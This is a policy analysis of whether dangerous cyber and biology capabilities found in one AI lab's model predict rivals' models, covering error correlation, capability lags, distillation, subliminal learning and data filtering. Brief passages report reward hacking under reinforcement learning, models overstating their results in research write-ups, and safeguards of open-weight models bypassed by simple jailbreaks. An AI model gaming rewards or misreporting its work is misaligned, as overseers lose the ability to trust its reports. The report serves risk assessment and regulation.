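In the hacking example, the specific parts of models' scores were unrelated across labs. They may be related in practice, since labs train their models on similar internet text and copy each other's methods. If the specific parts correlate at 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 10, half of the source model's extra 4 points would carry over to the rival, raising its expected score to 82 and its chance of reaching 75 from 69% to 79%.

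Researchers have looked for this kind of link by comparing mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and asked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
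| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had publicly described any link between them.

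Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two good models will agree often just by being right. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect from chance. If two unrelated models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance, while two that are each 50% accurate would match on half. The corrected measure, called error consistency, divides the excess agreement by the most excess there could be:

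k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two 90% models match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A k of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a version called CAPA, which keeps the formula for k but calculates observed agreement from the probability each model gives to every answer option. For questions with n options, chance agreement becomes p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the right answer. The paper sorts 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

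Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how to read results like these. Two models can agree just because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. When the three researchers reanalysed the two leaderboards and accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

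But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same answers they were comparing, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, and the similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

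If models from different labs succeed and fail on the same tasks, one lab's success is evidence about another's, whether the cause is task difficulty or shared training. The dispute over the cause therefore matters less for deciding whether to restrict a rival's model. It becomes important when someone extends the pattern to a new kind of task, because the multiple-choice questions that today's models get wrong may be a poor guide to how hard it is for models to write exploits.

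### Whether the strongest models agree most

Most of the models in the leaderboard studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested newer ones as judges, asking them to choose the better of two responses. Three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the three together supplied only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

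Whether leading models came from the same company made almost no difference to how similar their errors were. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07. Adjusting for how difficult each question was for the small models left the similarity among the leading models almost unchanged. This weakens the explanation that leading models share errors because some questions are harder, but doesn't rule it out, since a question can be hard for strong models for reasons that don't show up in weak ones. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled question.

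Results from other tests are mixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But on the common-sense trick questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), the five most similar pairs of models all came from a group of weaker, open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covered 62 tasks, the errors of the two best performers, a Claude and a Gemini model, were almost unrelated (r = 0.12), while errors within a group of worse performers correlated at 0.90.

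Stronger models seem to make more similar mistakes on knowledge questions and when judging responses, but not on trick questions. This may be because trick questions have an obvious wrong answer that weak models tend to give, while strong models fail less often and for more varied reasons. None of these studies measured agreement on dangerous tasks. They support a general expectation that leading labs' models will share strengths and weaknesses, but they do not provide a numerical estimate for decisions about hacking or biology.

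### Tests of hazardous knowledge

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence on whether hazardous knowledge rises with general ability. It derived a general-ability score for each of 26 chat models from ordinary benchmarks and compared these scores with results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.82.

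Resistance to jailbreaks, by contrast, was only weakly related to general ability, and more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. A rival model's general ability therefore helps to predict its hazardous knowledge but is of little use for predicting how well its safeguards work.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Capability tests ranked the models in similar orders even when they were meant to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often ranked them differently, even when the tests were meant to measure the same property. A finding about refusals is therefore hard to generalize from one test to another, and harder still from one lab's models to another's.

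Desai and colleagues also found that scoring methods can make test results look similar. Tests graded by an AI model tended to rank models in a similar order, and sharing this grading method predicted agreement between tests better than measuring the same concept did. If two labs use an AI judge to grade their dangerous-capability tests, some of the agreement in their results may come from the grading.

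Hazardous knowledge also has a specific part. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for four open-weight models that it treats as similarly capable:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The two models built for coding scored lowest in both subjects. Someone who judged all four models by their programming would probably have overestimated how well those two would do in chemistry.

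The biosecurity organisation SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch's general index and covers models from nine companies. A separate index for biology can show when a model's ability in that field differs from its general ability. Scores have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones. A model that is newer or has a higher general score is therefore not necessarily better at biology.

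### Why a high correlation can mislead

Most of these correlations come from samples that mix weak and strong models. The sample in Ren and colleagues ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to one of the largest open models of its time. The large model's greater knowledge of virology is obvious without a test. A regulator has to compare a few of the most capable models, and the same data can be much less informative for that comparison.

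Statisticians call this restriction of range, and the formula from the start of the section shows how it works. If general ability has a standard deviation of σ_g across the sample and the specific part has one of σ_u, the correlation between ability and score is:

r = w·σ_g / √(w²·σ_g² + σ_u²)

Suppose general ability has a weight of 1 in the test score, and the standard deviation of the specific part, σ_u, is 5 points. In a sample of weak and strong models, the standard deviation of general ability, σ_g, might be 15, which gives a correlation of 0.95 between general ability and test score. Among the few strongest models, σ_g might be only 2, and the correlation falls to 0.37. It falls only because these models differ less in general ability. The specific part varies as much as before, so the error in predicting any one model's score is just as large. Two leading models with equal general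 ability would still typically differ by about 7 points.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the source of the 0.73 median, cautions that some correlations are high partly because the benchmarks cover a wide range of models, even though current models do differ on those tests. One benchmark, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The comparison with human ability tests has the same problem, since people vary far less than a 2019 model and a 2025 one.

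The five best coding models in Amin's sample scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points. A rule that treated models as equivalent because their coding scores were similar would have grouped together models that differed considerably in science.

Close scores can also mean that a test is too easy, like the exploit task in Amazon's report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of leading models that each answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by a single answer. A small gap is better evidence that models are alike when the top scores are well below the maximum. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the five best models on a test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens were within one percentage point of each other, and the top score was only 61%.

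A finding about one leading model can carry over to the others even when the correlation among them is low. A low correlation means that general ability is a poor guide to which of them is best, but a regulator may not need to know that. If a score of 50 counts as dangerous and the leading models are all likely to score between 70 and 90, they are all probably dangerous, whatever their order. The value of testing a rival depends on how far its predicted score is from the threshold, compared with the size of the specific part. If the prediction is 30 points above the threshold and specific parts vary by 5, testing would add little. If it is only 3 points above, the rival has roughly a one-in-four chance of falling short, and the only way to find out is to test it.

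## How soon other labs reached the same cyber and biology capabilities

General test scores allow only a guess about what an untested rival model can do. In 2026, government testers gave several labs' models the same hacking tasks, which makes it possible to check such guesses. OpenAI matched one of Claude Mythos Preview's main results within a month. Chinese open-weight models took three to five months to come close, and models from Google and Meta scored zero on a test where Mythos Preview had some success.

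A lag usually means the time between two models' release dates. This is a rough measure because companies hold finished models for different lengths of time before release. Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, points out in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that a rival may already have an equally capable model that it has not announced.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks

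Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and on the simulated corporate attack described earlier. No model could complete the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. In the simulated attack, it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

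OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month. It finished the whole corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The two were also close on shorter tasks, which AISI grades by how long a human expert would need. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, every time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

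In February, AISI had estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both models substantially exceeded that trend. A regulator who read about Mythos Preview in early April and guessed that OpenAI's next model would make a similar jump would have been right.

The later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack twice as often as GPT-5.5, and no other model solved the industrial-control simulation. But with only ten attempts, either difference could be luck.

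Larger tests give clearer evidence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares four models on ExploitBench and on CTF Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and earns credit for each of 16 steps towards a full exploit, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI turned off the filters and other external safeguards for the three American models but left their refusal training in place.

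| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5's lead on CTF Archive is within the margin of error, but Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench is far outside it. By the end of April, OpenAI had therefore matched Anthropic on capture-the-flag challenges and probably on simple network attacks, but it was clearly behind at building exploits, the skill that had most worried Anthropic.

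OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol 80 days after the Mythos announcement and described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top US models averaged 76.2% on that test by late July.

### Was Mythos exceptional?

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, and they often cited GPT-5.5's similar scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This suggests Anthropic had a real lead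 of around four months, although the intervals overlap.

Epoch found two reasons why people had seen no gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests that were too easy for both models. ExploitBench and a similar test called ExploitGym came out later and were hard enough to show the gap.

These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a flaw it has been told about. The evidence on how well models find flaws is much weaker. Epoch found that the 21 organisations it examined recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was giving out up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and an older model might also have found many of these vulnerabilities with that much searching.

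The security startup AISLE said that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this is only partial evidence that the smaller models match Mythos Preview. Curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, provides stronger evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code, and Mythos Preview found just one more low-severity flaw, along with four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, however, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers.

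Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This seems right on the evidence so far. Other labs may therefore have had no lag in finding flaws, or even been ahead, since older models from several labs could already do much of it.

Something similar happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that Sol discovered new zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. But GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe ones, so Irregular treated the ability as one the previous generation already had. So a model can have a capability before anyone looks hard enough to find it. The exploit from Amazon's report, which eight other models reproduced, also fits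 this pattern.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight release matters more than another closed one because nobody can withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well.

The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released on 16 June. It performed like Opus 4.6 (February) on short hacking tasks, but only got as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in longer network simulations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's separate tests also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, but matched its overall ability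 to an older model, GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Anyone judging GLM-5.2 by its general scores would therefore have underestimated its hacking ability.

Another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was about five months behind on short tasks. In the corporate attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. AISI could not tell whether models got stuck there because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long task.

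A lag in months can be turned into a rough difference in ability. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks this fraction as long:

fraction = 2^(−L/D)

If the length of tasks that models can reliably do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, an open-weight model four months behind the best closed model should manage tasks 55% as long, and one seven months behind should manage tasks 36% as long. When the best closed model can reliably do four-hour tasks, the best open-weight model should therefore manage tasks of roughly 1.4 to 2.2 hours. This calculation assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just jumped ahead of the trend. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

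Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and the British and American institutes tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole corporate attack in 1 of 10 attempts, which four closed models had already done. On average, it reached step 17, close to Opus 4.6's result in February, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

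So Kimi K3 had matched Mythos Preview in being able to complete the attack, but not in how reliably it did so. That gap matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds six times in ten needs three. Against a network with no defenders, 22 attempts take only computing time, but real defenders might notice the first few.

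Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on cyber tasks, and held back the weights for two weeks because of the risk. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score.

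The ExploitBench score is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview just over four months earlier. Different testers produced the two figures, but this probably affects the comparison by only a few points, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one government test and 24% in another. A larger worry is that Z.ai had trained for this kind of task. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did worse than Western ones on other security and coding tests.

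Whether GLM-5.3 had really caught up with Mythos Preview is disputed. Anthropic's researchers thought it more or less had. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", five months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 stands on Epoch's index where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. That would put it at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular also found it behind the leaders, although it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model (reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled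 tests, researchers say*, 2026). The two views are compatible if GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which Z.ai had trained it for, and further behind at most other things.

GLM-5.3 could be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

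In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model was still about as good as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest network AISI had built. Mythos 5 had come out four and a half months before Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", so the spring jump had reached open-weight models after roughly the usual delay.

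The GLM models that reached these capabilities had weak safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks with its normal safeguards on, and it refused none of them. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its tests had not shown that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. But Anthropic could no longer rule this out, which under its policy was enough reason to apply the stronger safeguards.

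A week later, Adler predicted that other developers would reach the same point within months. Adler argued that Anthropic had no secret technique and that anyone with enough data and chips could train a similar model. The Chinese company DeepSeek had set a precedent by roughly matching OpenAI's o1 reasoning model about four months after OpenAI first showed it.

OpenAI was next, eight weeks after Anthropic. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google followed on 1 August, ten weeks after Anthropic. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early-warning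 threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Google sets this threshold below the level it considers critical.

Adler's prediction looks very good on these dates, but they only record when each company changed its own judgement. None of the three had proved that its model was over the line, and each had drawn the line itself. A shared test gives a different order. The Virology Capabilities Test asks 322 questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), who developed it, reported these scores in April 2025, a month before Opus 4 came out:

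| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Expert virologists, on questions in their own specialities | 22.1% |

All three companies already had models that beat the experts. OpenAI had the highest score, yet it did not rate o3 as High. The Anthropic model in the table was older than the other two, so its ranking is weak evidence of how Opus 4 would compare. But a regulator who took the Opus 4 announcement as the first appearance of a new ability and waited for rivals to catch up would have overlooked models already in use. Anthropic may have made the first announcement mainly because it was more cautious.

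The virology test measures knowledge, and the laboratory trial described earlier suggests that knowledge may not be enough to do the physical work. There is also much less evidence on how far open-weight models lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did, and in more detail. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about the model's safeguards but doesn't show how capable it is.

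### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say they told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They do not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

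This may be the clearest case of two labs reaching a dangerous capability at almost the same time. If officials had heard about the weakness from only one company, they would have had good reason to ask the other to check its unreleased models. However, the lag between the two discoveries is hard to estimate, because the companies chose a common date for the announcement and did not say when each made its discovery or whether they found the same weakness. The case is also a poor guide to how often this happens, since the companies would not have made a joint statement if only one had succeeded.

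### Rivals that fell short

Irregular's CyScenarioBench measures how often a model completes a cyberattack from start to finish. Mythos Preview did so in 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Epoch AI collected the figures from the companies' reports and confirmed with Irregular that they are comparable.

Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so its age explains some of the difference. A score of zero also doesn't measure how far behind a model is, and either model might have been one small improvement away from its first success. Still, a rule that extended the Mythos finding to every large US lab's current model would have restricted two models that never completed the task in these tests.

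Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gives an example from AI research, which matters for safety because a model that does it well might speed up the development of more dangerous ones. In October, Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models dated from June and were among the strongest in the world. Their write-ups overstated their results, so Epoch could not have learned these figures by asking the models.

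This was a single research problem, and a different one might have reversed the models' order. Neither model came near the human result, so the test showed no dangerous capability in either. But if the threshold had been 10%, Sol would have crossed it, and a regulator who assumed Fable was similar would have been wrong.

### The lags compared

| First result | Rival | Test | Scores, first model and rival | Lag |
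|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Complete corporate attack | 3 of 10 and 3 of 10 | Under 1 month |
| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitBench | Competitive, according to OpenAI | Under 3 months |
| Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Complete corporate attack | 3 of 10 and 1 of 10 | 3 months, less reliable |
| Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | ExploitBench | 57.2% and 54.4% | 4 months, nearly level |
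| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Three simulated networks | Comparable | 4 to 5 months |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Each company's biology threshold | No shared score | 8 weeks |
| Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Each company's biology threshold | No shared score | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 | Each other | Weaknesses in cryptography | Not published | Unknown |

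The table makes rivals look faster than they are because it leaves out models that never caught up, such as Muse Spark. The first rival to catch up will also usually be faster than a rival picked at random. For example, if five labs each have an independent 20% chance of matching a finding within three months, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the labs tend to succeed or fail together, the probability is lower, but still at least 20%.

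For this reason, a finding may predict what rivals will have in a few months better than it predicts what a given rival has today. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Google's and Meta's current models could not do the same, but OpenAI was close within weeks and people could download something similar by the autumn. Governments used the finding as a forecast. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away.

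The main exception is an ability that was already common before anyone tested for it, as seems to have been true of virology knowledge in 2025 and finding software flaws in 2026. In those cases, the first models to check are those already on sale. For a new ability, the lag gives a rough date for testing the next models. After April 2026, that meant testing Chinese open-weight models between July and October, before their developers published the weights.

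## Why some findings carry over to other models and others do not

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack within a month, while models from Google and Meta scored zero on another hacking test. Part of the reason is how labs make their models. The leading labs use much of the same web text, train with similar methods and buy similar amounts of computing power, so their models tend to develop similar abilities. A lab's own choices, such as removing a subject from the training data, make its model differ from the others. In the earlier formula, s = w·g + u, the shared causes mostly raise general ability, g, across the industry, while a lab's own choices mostly affect the specific part, u.

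### Shared data and methods

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Labs that collect the same pages give their models the same facts, including ones nobody meant to teach. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents in 2019, and that short French phrases in some of them were enough for the researchers to draw basic French out of the model. Fragments about viruses or software flaws could work the same way, so two labs may end up with models that share dangerous knowledge neither lab looked for. *Position* (2026) points out that someone who filters or manipulates public data can also change other developers' models without those developers knowing.

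Training methods also spread between labs, and so do the faults they produce. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers began to encounter reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole, when they used this method for complex work such as programming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found that R1-Zero, which had gone through more reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes substantially more often than V3. But the amount of reward hacking differs between labs that share a method. Across the benchmark's 13 models from four labs, rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

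### What a student model learns from its teacher

Distillation links labs more directly, because one lab trains its model (the student) on the answers of another lab's model (the teacher). The student mostly learns what those answers show. Rathi and Radford describe a 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which the teacher had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge without removing it, and a little more training usually brings it back. But when Lee and colleagues trained new models from scratch on such a teacher's outputs, the students could match models that had only seen harmless data, so the hidden knowledge apparently did not pass on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that these students had at most 500 million parameters, which makes the result weak evidence about the largest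 models.

If a rival distils a model that refuses to write exploits, the new model probably won't learn exploit-writing from the refusals. It may still learn coding and reasoning, and Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to such general skills. Distillation therefore probably spreads hacking ability more easily than it spreads facts about pathogens that the original model withholds.

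A student model can also pick up a teacher model's dispositions from training data that seems unrelated to them, which is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Researchers have reproduced this with several OpenAI models and with small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also pick up related traits, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss some of what passed on.

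Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, found it mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model, meaning the same parameters before the extra training began. A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small shift δ in those parameters. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small parameter changes. If training penalises the squared difference between the two outputs, one small step moves the student's parameters by

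Δ = η·JᵀJδ

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is

δᵀΔ = η·‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's shift, or at least not away from it, even when the prompt is only a list of numbers. This guarantee does not hold for a student with a different base model, because its J is different.

Big labs normally pretrain their own base models, so hidden traits should rarely pass from one lab's models to another's. The risk is greater when a company builds on someone else's open-weight model. Even a shared base may not be enough if, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests, the transfer depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

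### Computing power and missing data

Models trained with similar computing power tend to have similar abilities, but only in subjects that their training data covers. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the educational web pages they used to train models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual tokens (words or parts of words), the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. Removing whole documents was less effective, leaving the model equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

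The gap widened as the models grew. A model's prediction error on a subject, L, typically falls with training compute, C, according to a power law:

L = A·C^(−α)

Filtering lowers the exponent for the filtered subject from α to a smaller value β. An unfiltered model can then match the error of a filtered model trained with compute C by using compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the slowdown is proportional to C^(1 − β/α). If β were half of α, every hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. Someone who judged models only by their training compute would treat a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same compute as equals. If the trend holds at larger scales, this mistake would be greatest for the largest models.

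O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar experiment on hazardous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same architecture and the same amount of text (550 billion tokens). They trained one model on the unfiltered collection. For the others, they removed any text containing at least two terms from a list based on documents about dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the collection. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used for training.

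O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier, to measure what the models had lost. A model can get 46% of this part's four-option questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, the models had no apparent net loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

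The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, so a customer who adapted a filtered model for a harmless purpose would be unlikely to bring the knowledge back by accident.

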